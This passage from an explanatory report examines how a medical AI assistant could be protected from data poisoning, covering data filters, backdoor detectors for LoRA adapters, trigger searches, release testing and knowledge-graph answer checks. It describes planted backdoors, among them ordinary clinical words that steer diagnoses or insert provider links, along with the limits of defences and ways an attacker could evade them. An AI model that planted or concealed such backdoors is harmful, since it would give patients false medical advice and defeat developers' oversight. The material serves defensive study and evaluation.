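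### Outliers and ordinary clinical prose

Outlier detection converts each example to one or more numbers and flags examples whose values are far from the rest. These numbers may be an embedding, which represents the text's content, or the text's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. It finds gibberish, damaged files, text in the wrong language and triggers made of random characters.

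A perplexity filter can easily miss a fluent falsehood. Suppose a false answer has 120 tokens and differs from a correct one in a single token, to which the filter's model gives a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9. The loss on that token is about 2.9 higher, but the average loss over the answer rises by only 0.024, which increases perplexity by about 2.4%. The perplexity of two doctors' notes could easily differ by more than that because of writing style alone. Real notes are also full of abbreviations and typing errors, so they may have higher perplexity than poison written by a language model.

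### SCOUT

A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary clinical word too. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, planted three backdoors of this kind, two in medical models and one in a mental health model:

- In the Fever attack, the word "fever" pushed a model that chooses among 22 diagnoses towards ones related to hypertension.
- In the Referral attack, words about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider and add a booking link.
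- In the ViralApp attack, the name of a fictional social media platform made a model classify people as healthy when it should have identified social media addiction.

Their defence, SCOUT, measures how much each word affects a model's decision, however natural the word looks. It starts by training a temporary model on a balanced subset of the suspect data. Then, for each training text $x$ labelled with the diagnosis under suspicion, $c$, it removes one word $w$ at a time and calculates

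$$S(w,x,c) = f(x)[c] - f(x \setminus w)[c]$$

Here $f(x)[c]$ is the temporary model's raw score for diagnosis $c$, and $x \setminus w$ is the text without the word. If the score for hypertension is 4.0 with "fever" and 1.0 without it, the word contributes 3.0 in that text. SCOUT averages the contribution over all texts with that label that contain the word:

$$\bar{S}(w,c) = \frac{1}{|T_w|}\sum_{x\in T_w} S(w,x,c)$$

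$T_w$ is the set of those texts. A word becomes a suspected trigger if its average is above a chosen percentile. SCOUT then deletes every example that has label $c$ and contains a suspected trigger, and the engineers train the final model on the rest. SCOUT added 19–32% to the training time.

Afane and colleagues compared SCOUT with four older defences. ONION looks for words that disrupt the flow of the text, and STRIP alters the input and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. MDP hides words and measures how much the model's internal representation changes, while BTU looks for tokens whose weights changed abnormally during training. The table gives the attack success rate under each condition, averaged over five runs and poison shares of 5%, 8% and 10%:

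| Attack | Model | No defence | Best older defence | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViralApp | DistilBERT | 100% | 46% (MDP) | 44% |
| ViralApp | RoBERTa-tiny | 95% | 31% (MDP) | 29% |
| ViralApp | MobileBERT | 100% | 22% (MDP) | 25% |
| Fever | DistilBERT | 94% | 37% (BTU) | 31% |
| Fever | RoBERTa-tiny | 69% | 25% (BTU) | 28% |
| Fever | MobileBERT | 96% | 42% (BTU) | 25% |
| Referral | SmolLM2-135M | 68% | 47% (MDP) | 41% |
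| Referral | DialoGPT-small | 100% | 58% (MDP) | 23% |
| Referral | OPT-125M | 74% | 40% (MDP) | 35% |
| Referral | GPT2-medium | 31% | 0% (ONION) | 0% |
| Referral | GPT2-large | 70% | 33% (MDP) | 35% |
| Referral | DialoGPT-medium | 100% | 78% (ONION) | 23% |
| Referral | Pythia-1B | 90% | 69% (BTU) | 52% |

SCOUT beat the best older defence in nine of the 13 rows, tied in one and did worse in three. This comparison slightly understates SCOUT's advantage, because a hospital couldn't know in advance which older defence would work best. But the trigger still worked at least 23% of the time in 12 of the rows, and more than half the time in Pythia-1B, the largest model.

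ONION is much less effective when the trigger is ordinary vocabulary. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 5% and 9% when the triggers were rare, meaningless words in news articles, but the Fever attack, which uses ordinary vocabulary, still succeeded 51–73% of the time. SCOUT is similarly weak against triggers based on writing style, because no single word carries a style. When the trigger was a biblical style, the attack still succeeded 42–67% of the time after SCOUT was applied.

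The results may not carry over to Larkfield's batch. Pythia-1B has only about a billion weights, and the lowest poison share tested was 20 times Larkfield's 0.25%. SCOUT also needs a suspected target, which is easy to supply when a model chooses from 22 diagnoses but not when it writes free text. A percentile threshold will normally flag some words even in clean data, and deleting every hypertension example that mentions fever also removes genuine examples of patients who had both. One accuracy result also looks doubtful, because DistilBERT's accuracy on diagnoses rose from 79% to 94% after SCOUT while the other models' barely changed.

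Word scores would probably reveal little about a claim that has no trigger, because removing "clarithromycin" from a question about the two drugs should change a correct model's answer too.

### Medical references and outdated guidance

Software can check the claims themselves by extracting statements from each answer, such as "clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin", and comparing them with drug labels, treatment guidelines or a knowledge graph. Alber and colleagues proposed using a knowledge graph to screen a model's answers, and the same comparison can be run on training examples. This check should catch many of the 250 false answers, because drug labels list the combination as contraindicated.

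Software that checks training examples against a drug reference would miss a claim about a drug the reference doesn't cover, a false step in an otherwise correct explanation, or an answer that leaves out a warning. Advice that depends on the dose or the patient's kidney function is also hard to reduce to a short statement. Because so few examples are poisoned, the software can also produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and the software flags 90% of those and 2% of the clean ones, it flags 225 poisoned examples and 1,995 clean ones. Only about one in ten flagged examples is poisoned, but reading 2,220 examples is still far less work than reading 100,000.

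Some of the flagged examples will be outdated rather than malicious. Since 2011, the American label has limited simvastatin to 20 mg a day for patients who also take amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. A doctor who prescribed 40 mg with amlodipine in 2009 was following the label of the time. A check against today's label would flag both that doctor's note and a deliberately false one. Both may come from a real clinic and read as if a competent doctor wrote them, and neither has to contain anything unusual.

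The most useful evidence is the date and archived versions of the guidance. If the 2009 label supports the note, the advice is probably just old. If no version ever supported it, someone made a mistake or invented it, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which. Old advice can harm a patient as much as a planted falsehood, so Larkfield should keep it out of its example answers or state clearly that it no longer applies. Models can also contain outdated medical knowledge before they are trained on any new data, which is the subject of *Facts Fade Fast* (2025).

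### Tracing a wrong answer to its examples

Influence functions estimate which training examples are responsible for a particular output. Larkfield would first have to train a trial model on the batch and find a wrong answer, so this check can't screen the batch on its own. The estimate is

$$I(z,z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the wrong answer, and $H$ describes how the slopes of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, change as the weights move. A high value suggests that without $z$ the model would have been less likely to give the wrong answer. Leaving out $H$ gives the comparison of slopes used earlier to explain how one example affects another question. Calculating $H$ exactly is impractical. Even for one LoRA adapter with 131,000 weights, it has about 17 billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

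Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested three approximations of influence functions on two models with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, then measured how often the training example ranked most influential for a harmful answer was harmful. They also tested a simpler method that selects training examples whose internal representation in the model resembles that of the answer.

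| Harmful share | Influence functions, Llama-2 | Influence functions, Mistral | Similarity, Llama-2 | Similarity, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93–95% | 83–93% | 98% | 100% |
| 25% | 29–53% | 8–35% | 98% | 98% |
| 8% | 0.1–7% | 10–21% | 98% | 96% |

Similarity search was far better at finding one harmful example than at finding all of them. When 8% of the examples were harmful, only about 10 of the 20 it ranked highest were harmful when using Llama-2, and about three when using Mistral. The task was also easier than Larkfield's, because instructions for a crime have little in common with ordinary requests, whereas a false answer about two drugs closely resembles a correct one about the same drugs. A similarity search would probably return both answers.

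Other results are more favourable. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports using influence functions to find and suppress toxic training examples for models with billions of weights. For *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small models with and without the text that taught a fact or a grammatical pattern. They found the examples ranked as influential were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

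Sindlinger and colleagues also note that influence functions estimate the effect of removing a single example, so they can miss the combined effect of a group. This matters for poisoning because if 250 examples contain the same false claim, removing one may change almost nothing. They cite earlier research in which an ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at retrieving examples that state a given fact. Once Larkfield has seen the wrong answer, searching the batch for both drug names is probably the best place to start.

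### What doctors can find in a sample

Doctors can judge an answer in context, but they can't read 100,000 examples. If $n$ is the number of examples they read at random, $s$ is the poison share and $r$ is the chance that a doctor recognises a poisoned example, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-rs)^n$$

Larkfield's doctors read 500 examples, and the fraction of poisoned examples is $s = 0.0025$. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned example is $1 - 0.9975^{500}$, or about 71%. If a doctor recognises a poisoned example 30% of the time, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.99925^{500}$, or about 31%. To raise that chance to 95%, the doctors would have to read about 4,000 examples, which would take 133 hours at two minutes each.

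Even 31% may be too high, because the formula treats each reading as an independent chance to catch a false answer. A doctor who doesn't know about the interaction will probably miss every false answer about it. If 30% of doctors know about it and one doctor reads the whole sample, the chance of catching a false answer is 30% of 71%, or about 21%. Splitting the sample among several doctors would raise that chance.

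Choosing which examples to read helps much more. Suppose 400 examples mention both drugs, including all 250 poisoned ones. If several doctors read 20 of these 400, again with a 30% chance of recognizing each poisoned example, they have about a 98% chance of catching at least one. Larkfield can't do this for every pair of drugs, but it could sample separately from the combinations most likely to cause serious harm. It could also give the doctors drug labels to check the examples against, which should raise $r$.

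Reviewers can't catch clean-label poison by looking for wrong labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses this term for poisoned data whose labels must look correct to a human reviewer. Keeping the labels correct may weaken the attack, as it did in Lyu's experiment.

Automated reviewers can read far more data than doctors can. The AI agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) inspects the dataset, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and assigns a risk level. GPT-4 failed to spot malicious medical answers in Yang and colleagues' test, which is a reason to treat such an agent's approval cautiously, though newer models may do better.

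### When no one can see all the data

Hospitals that train a model jointly don't share their records, so each can screen only its own. Clean and poisoned examples are hard to tell apart in a small dataset, and a hospital with mostly poisoned data may mistake its few clean examples for the outliers. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for sharing enough information to correct this without sharing records.

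Before training starts, each hospital calculates how every one of its examples would change part of the LoRA adapter in the model's last layer. This gives a grid of slopes, $g$, for each example. The hospital then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses:

$$\hat{g} = C_M\, g\, C_N^{\top}$$

$C_M$ and $C_N$ are fixed grids of cosine values for a grid with $M$ rows and $N$ columns. The result, $\hat{g}$, describes that grid as a mixture of slow and fast variations. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier findings that backdoors show up more in the slow (low-frequency) variations. A backdoor links many different inputs to one output, which is a simpler pattern than ordinary question answering, and models learn it faster.

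Each hospital groups its examples by these patterns and sends only the average of its largest group to the coordinator. The coordinator groups these averages, treats the largest group as clean and sends that group's average back to the hospitals. Each hospital then repeats the grouping with this average included and trains only on the group that contains it. The averages that hospitals share match no real record, but an average of very few records could still reveal something about them.

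The main tests used four general question-answering datasets, none of them medical. The researchers divided each dataset among 25 simulated participants and poisoned 10% of each participant's examples. The four triggers were rare words, a sentence, words scattered through the prompt, and a biblical style. Each made the model add a misleading sentence with a link. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 21–100% of the time. ProtegoFed found 92–100% of the poisoned examples and cut the success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. It added about 13 seconds, or 1%, to the training time.

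Methods that look for unusual participants mostly failed in these tests because every participant had the same share of poisoned data. Some of the examples ProtegoFed discarded were clean, about a quarter in the worst of its main results. When no data was poisoned, screening lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

ProtegoFed assumes that participants are honest and that clean data dominate overall. It still worked when 60% of participants had mostly poisoned data, but the poison came from two attackers with different triggers, so neither attacker's data formed the largest group. When 40% of participants deliberately sent poisoned updates, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time with ProtegoFed alone. Adding a filter for suspicious updates reduced the success rate to zero.

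Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and linked one trigger to four different outputs. ProtegoFed then found only 62% of the poisoned examples, and nearly three quarters of the examples it flagged were clean. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so the researchers see little danger in it. But false medical advice also varies in wording, often has no trigger, and can change a model's answers without producing one fixed sentence. The 250 false answers in Larkfield's batch may therefore lack the simple pattern that ProtegoFed detects.

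## Testing an updated model before release

Suppose the 250 false answers about simvastatin and clarithromycin pass every data check, and Larkfield trains the next version of its assistant on them. The company can still keep that version from patients if its release tests expose the false claim. Standard medical exam questions probably won't expose it, because almost none of them concern the two drugs.

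### What exam scores reveal about a poisoned model

Yang and colleagues, whose poisoned fine-tuning cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations to 20.4%, also gave the clean and poisoned versions three standard sets of medical questions. MedQA and MedMCQA contain exam questions, and PubMedQA asks about research abstracts. Each cell gives the score after clean training and then the score after poisoned training:

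| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Prescribing | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Choice of diagnostic tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

On MedQA, the poisoned vaccine model scored three points below the clean one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which gives the difference a standard error of about 1.6, so the gap could just barely be due to chance. The other two MedQA pairs differ less, and in one of them the poisoned model scored higher.

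The drops of 3.7 points on MedMCQA after vaccine training and 6.5 points on PubMedQA after prescribing training are both more than three standard errors, which is too large to describe all these scores as being on the same level, as Yang and colleagues do. Larkfield would still have had little warning, because it would have only the poisoned model's score. The three clean models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7% on PubMedQA, so 61.2% would look almost normal. The 69.9% on MedMCQA is further from the clean models' scores, but an engineer couldn't tell from it that the model now advised most patients against a vaccine.

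General tests have the same weakness. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean models that had otherwise had the same training. Average accuracy on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' accuracy. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. However, the score fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to write negatively. A developer would probably welcome a higher truthfulness score rather than investigate it.

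### Checking weights and rewording questions

Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of poison in the weights. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.3 70B on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned, and found that the largest weights in the adapters grew with the share of poisoned data. This growth was clearer in the $B$ matrices than in the $A$ matrices. The weights may grow simply because moving a model away from its usual answers requires larger changes.

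Larkfield couldn't judge a single adapter by the size of its weights, because there is no normal size for comparison. A higher learning rate, longer training or correct but unfamiliar material could also produce large weights. The company would need clean adapters trained with the same settings on similar data. It might be able to use adapters from earlier updates if their data were clean.

The overall size of an adapter's changes is a weak sign of poisoning. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measured how well it distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones in three model families. The AUC was 0.57 to 0.61, barely better than guessing.

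Yang and colleagues then tried to weaken the planted behaviour by shrinking the adapter's weights:

$$x' = x\,(1-\alpha e^{-x})$$

Here $x$ is a weight, $x'$ is its new value and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0.002 and 0.016. At best, this repair cut the attack success rate on the X-ray task from 100% to 72%, and it did less on other tasks. The X-ray task is also a poor test of the repair, because the clean version of this model already ordered X-rays for 88% of patients. The size of the drop is puzzling too, because $e^{-x}$ is about 1 for weights close to zero, so the formula as printed reduces each of them by less than 2%. Someone should repeat the experiment before a company relies on the repair.

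Rewording the input worked better. When GPT-4o rewrote the test prompts, the attack success rate fell by about 43 percentage points on average for the poisoned GPT-4o, but by only 17 points for the poisoned Llama-3.3 70B. The difference may be because GPT-4o produced the new wording. An attacker who expects rewording can largely cancel its effect.

Larkfield could ask every test question in several ways and investigate when the answers disagree. This could expose a false claim that the model repeats only when a question contains particular phrases. If the model has learned the claim more generally, it will give the same false answer each time, and a check for consistency alone will miss the error. Clean models also give inconsistent answers sometimes, so the engineers would have to compare the rate of disagreement with that of earlier versions.

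Another language model may not be able to grade the answers either, since GPT-4 almost never distinguished malicious answers from clean ones in Yang and colleagues' test. Larkfield's doctors should therefore use drug labels and guidelines to write the correct answers before they test the updated model.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

In a more useful release test, the engineers ask the old and new versions the same questions, with the same settings, and report the results separately for each drug, disease and patient group. They must keep these questions out of the training data and make sure the update loop doesn't collect the test conversations. Otherwise the model could learn the answers to the test and still give patients false advice.

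Suppose that Larkfield asks 300 questions about blood thinners. The versions agree on 285 of them. On 12 of the other 15, the old version was right and the new one is wrong, and on three it is the other way round. If the update had made no difference to accuracy, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 12 or more going against the new version would then be

$$P = \sum_{k=12}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \approx 1.8\%$$

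where $\binom{15}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ questions out of 15. This is reasonable evidence that the update harmed the model's advice on blood thinners. A single score across all of medicine would hide a loss this small.

Testing many topics produces false alarms. With 200 topics and a threshold of 1.8%, three or four will cross it by chance, so the engineers should retest every topic that crosses it, using new questions. A doctor should also read any newly wrong answer that could seriously harm a patient, even if it is the only one on its topic.

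Splitting the results by patient group matters because a false claim may affect only some people. An assistant could give sensible advice about ibuprofen to healthy adults but dangerous advice to people with kidney disease. Larkfield can test for this by repeating a question while changing one detail at a time, such as the patient's age, kidney function, pregnancy status or other medication.

The test should also ask for decisions, because a model can state a fact correctly and still fail to act on it, as Tian and Rizoiu found. For simvastatin and clarithromycin, the questions might take these forms:

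| Task for the assistant | What a correct answer includes |
|---|---|
| Say whether the two drugs are safe together | A clear no |
| Explain what someone on simvastatin should know before starting clarithromycin | The interaction, although the question doesn't mention one |
| Review a medication list that contains both | Advice to pause simvastatin or ask the doctor for another antibiotic |
| Draft a reply to a patient who names both brands but asks only about a cough | A warning that the patient didn't ask for |

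Since Larkfield has the weights, it can also compare the probabilities the two versions assign to the false answer. A rise from 1% to 30% is worth investigating even if the assistant's written answers haven't changed yet.

A comparison with the previous version can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the false claim entered the model two updates ago, both will fail the same questions and the engineers will see no change. They should also score each version against the doctors' answers, and compare it with an older version trained before the suspect data was added. Some changes will be intentional. When a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, the new version should disagree with the old one, and the doctors have to update their answers before the test.

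### How many questions each topic needs

Passing a few questions doesn't show that failures are rare. If the assistant fails on a topic with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ for which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, Larkfield needs about 300 questions on the topic without a single failure.

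| Questions with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and Larkfield would have to ask roughly 470 questions, with only one failure, to bring it back to 1%. Even a true failure rate of 1% may be too high. If 2,000 patients a year ask about the two drugs, 20 of them would get a false answer.

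The questions also have to be independent, and 300 versions of one question are not. Suppose that the doctors write 30 questions and software rewords each one to make ten. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent questions as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of versions of each question and $\rho$ is how strongly their results go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all pass or all fail). With $n = 300$, $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the test is worth only about 55 independent questions, and the upper limit rises to about 5.5%.

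Marking errors also weaken the result. If the doctors notice only 80% of the false answers, the limit after 300 apparent passes is 1.25% instead of 1%. Marking also takes the most time. At two minutes each, 300 open answers on one topic would take ten hours, and 200 topics would produce 60,000 answers. Software can mark yes-or-no answers, so Larkfield could make most of the questions yes-or-no and save the doctors' time for decisions about the most dangerous drugs.

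All these limits apply only to messages like the ones in the test. If a share $f$ of real messages contains a backdoor's trigger, the overall failure rate is

$$R = f a + (1-f)\,b$$

where $a$ is the failure rate with the trigger and $b$ is the rate without it. When no test question contains the trigger, the test measures only $b$. The assistant could pass a million questions and still give the false answer every time the trigger appears.

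Using real patients' messages helps only if the trigger is fairly common. If one message in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it. Larkfield can cover likely triggers, such as brand names and phrases from its own templates, by adding them to the questions. It can't do this for every possible string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers.

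### Searching for a trigger without a clean model

The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. In a simple search under these conditions, Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

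This result depends partly on the setup, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to an otherwise random list. A real defender could try every token in the vocabulary this way, but not every longer phrase. The search also takes a lot of computation, with about 3.6 million answers to generate and score for each model.

There were also many false leads. In one model trained to label harmful prompts, 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label, so the trigger's ranking first meant little. Hughes and colleagues point out that it is itself a warning sign when a model is this easy to mislead. They could remove most of the false leads by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's weights and the behaviour. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one.

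One of their backdoors resembles a plausible medical attack. It made the model write negatively about a public figure whenever a question concerned him, with no added trigger word. A drug's name could work the same way. Searching through random tokens would probably not reveal such a backdoor, but asking ordinary questions about the drug could.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which can lead it to write out pieces of its training data. The scanner then looks for recurring phrases and tests each one as a possible trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt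 and makes the output much less varied. Lyu had already used the shift in attention to detect backdoors in smaller models.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. By the calculation above, the true rate could be as high as 21%.

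False medical advice would be harder for the scanner to detect. Microsoft found that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, whereas false advice about a drug can vary with every patient. The scanner also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one check among several.

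### Comparing a finished model with its base

Larkfield has an advantage over the defender in ToxScreen because it still has the open model it started from. The updated model's weights differ from the open model's by the adapter's contribution, $BA$, which the engineers can examine directly.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns such differences into lists of words. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then estimates which output words each direction makes more likely. If a model was secretly trained to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top. In 11 of 12 tests, all on a model with four billion weights, the best version of the method placed a word naming the planted behaviour among its first ten.

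That figure isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for and someone auditing a real model wouldn't. It also has no matching false alarm rate. Petrowitsch and colleagues did train a control model for each backdoor, on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections in the backdoored models also appeared in the controls.

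Larkfield would need such a control too. An update on drug labels should make drug names more prominent even if every label is correct, so finding "clarithromycin" on the list would prove nothing. The engineers could train a second adapter without the suspect batch of data and see which words appear only in the first adapter's list. This comparison can still miss some attacks, and no method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood every attempt to evade it.

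Haselhorst and colleagues developed a comparison that doesn't require the exact base model. They train a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts that activate it.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 518 groups of prompts. In a model with a backdoor that triggered gushing praise of Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Related prompts without the trigger scored 3.7 above, which could direct an auditor to the right subject. For another backdoor, related prompts scored only 0.5 above, too small a difference to notice. The researchers had included a few of the groups because they were close to the triggers. A list of ordinary medical questions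 would cover many drugs but might not come as close to a real trigger. They report how highly the relevant prompts ranked, but not how often the test would flag a clean model.

### Detectors for LoRA adapters and their false alarms

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got much better results from the structure of an adapter's changes than from their size. Any matrix $BA$ of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ separate changes with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$. One of the detector's measures is the share that belongs to the strongest:

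$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_j}$$

With 16 equal strengths, $E$ is about 0.06. If the strongest is 8 and the other 15 are 0.5 each, $E$ is 0.52. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response may need only one strong change, which would raise $E$. The detector combines five such measures from each of four matrices.

The detector made no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. However, its training set had 500 labelled adapters per family, and the poisoned ones used the same two types of trigger as those in the test. The researchers also assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector. The test therefore doesn't show how well the detector would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

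*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a weight check can fail badly outside the conditions it was calibrated for. The check separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on test prompts with various phrases placed in front of them. It checks whether any phrase changes the output far more than the rest, or whether many do. It caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm, even when none of the phrases contained words from the trigger. He had set the threshold on the same 34 adapters, so the result looks better than it would on new ones, but the detector did carry over to the larger model without adjustment. The adapters only sorted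 prompts into two classes, though, so changes in the output were easy to see.

Published false alarm rates also count different things:

| Method | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, weights | 150 of 150 adapters | 0 of 150 clean adapters |
| Lelle, test phrases without the trigger's words | 83–87% of adapters | None, in a group of 34 clean and poisoned adapters |
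| Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights* | Up to 100% of requests with the trigger | Below 1% of ordinary requests |

The last row, from Petrowitsch and colleagues, counts individual requests, so it can't be compared with the share of clean models that a scanner would wrongly reject. The same is true of the result in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), where the detector flagged 5.2–7.6% of ordinary prompts given to clean models. That paper covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right.

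Larkfield can tolerate more false alarms than a public repository. It updates its model four times a year, so a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would delay one release about every five years. At the same rate, a repository with 200,000 clean adapters would have to investigate 10,000 of them. Missed attacks are the greater concern for Larkfield, and none of these detectors has a measured success rate for catching models poisoned to give false medical advice.

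The backdoor scanners also wouldn't help much with the 250 false answers if those contain no trigger. For these, Larkfield depends on asking the model about the two drugs. A hospital that licenses a finished cloud model usually has to test for backdoors by questioning the model too, because it can't examine the weights.

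## Checking answers while the model is in use

Suppose the new version of Larkfield's assistant passes its release tests but still contains the false claim about simvastatin and clarithromycin. The company can check each answer before a patient reads it. When a message triggers a backdoor, the false advice appears in the answer, so this check, unlike a release test, doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. However, the check has to run on every answer, and nearly all of them will be harmless.

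### Comparing an answer with a knowledge graph

The screen that Alber and colleagues proposed after their simulated attack on The Pile compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. If the assistant writes "You can take clarithromycin with your simvastatin", the screen works as follows:

1. Software extracts each medical claim as two terms and a relation, here "clarithromycin", "safe with" and "simvastatin".
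2. It matches the terms to concepts in the graph, so that a brand name and a generic name lead to the same entry.
3. It looks for the stated relation between the two concepts.
4. If the graph doesn't contain that relation, it flags the answer.

The graph should list these drugs as interacting, so the software finds no "safe with" relation and flags the answer. The software compares the answer with fixed database entries, which poisoning the assistant doesn't change.

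Software that flags every claim missing from a knowledge graph also flags true ones. These graphs usually record that two drugs interact but seldom that they don't, so the software may flag a correct statement that two drugs don't interact. An answer that discusses only the patient's cough and leaves out a drug interaction passes because it contains no false claim.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker called FAITH. It uses GPT-4o to extract the claims from a response, then matches their terms through the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and holds 3.4 million concepts. If a term has no match, FAITH marks the claim as unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. This avoids false alarms about new drugs but lets through false claims about them.

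For the other claims, FAITH finds the shortest path between the two concepts and calculates a score:

$$W = S\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\frac{e^{100\,c_i}}{u_{i-1}}+\frac{1}{u_{k-1}}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts on the path, including both ends, and $c_i$ measures how central concept $i$ is in the whole graph. $S$ is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the claimed relation, and $u_i$ measures how closely relation $i$ on the path is associated with the claimed relation in the graph. Each extra concept adds a term to the bracket and lowers the score, and a very general concept such as "infection" lowers it more than a specific one. A negative score suggests that the graph contradicts the claim.

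The weak point for drug safety is $S$, which the software calculates from embeddings. Embeddings often place opposites such as "indicated" and "contraindicated" close together because they occur in similar sentences. A dangerous claim could therefore score fairly well.

Twenty clinicians in the UK rated answers to 16 questions. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their ratings, compared with 0.08 for BLEU, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference answer. FAITH depends heavily on its graph, and it performed worse when the researchers deleted 20% of the concepts or added 20% false links. The researchers didn't test FAITH on a poisoned model.

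### What the published accuracy figures imply

Alber and colleagues report that their screen "captures 91.9% of harmful content (F1 = 85.7%)". The first figure is the recall, $R$, the share of harmful items that the screen flags. The F1 score combines recall with precision, $P$, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

$$R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

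$TP$ is the number of harmful items flagged, $FN$ the number of harmful items missed, and $FP$ the number of harmless items flagged. Solving the last equation for $P$ gives

$$P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.857\times0.919}{1.838-0.857}\approx0.803$$

So about 80% of the flags in the test were correct. Artsi and colleagues report a precision of 81.3% with the same recall and F1 score, but that precision and recall would give an F1 score of 86.3%. The discrepancy could be a misprint, and it is too small to affect the conclusions below.

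FAITH did less well on a harder task, finding the most incorrect claim in an answer. Clinicians marked this claim in each answer they had found fault with, and Zhou and colleagues checked whether FAITH picked out the same one. Its recall was 59%, its precision 65% and its F1 score 62%. In 84% of these answers, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest, which would at least help a doctor decide where to look.

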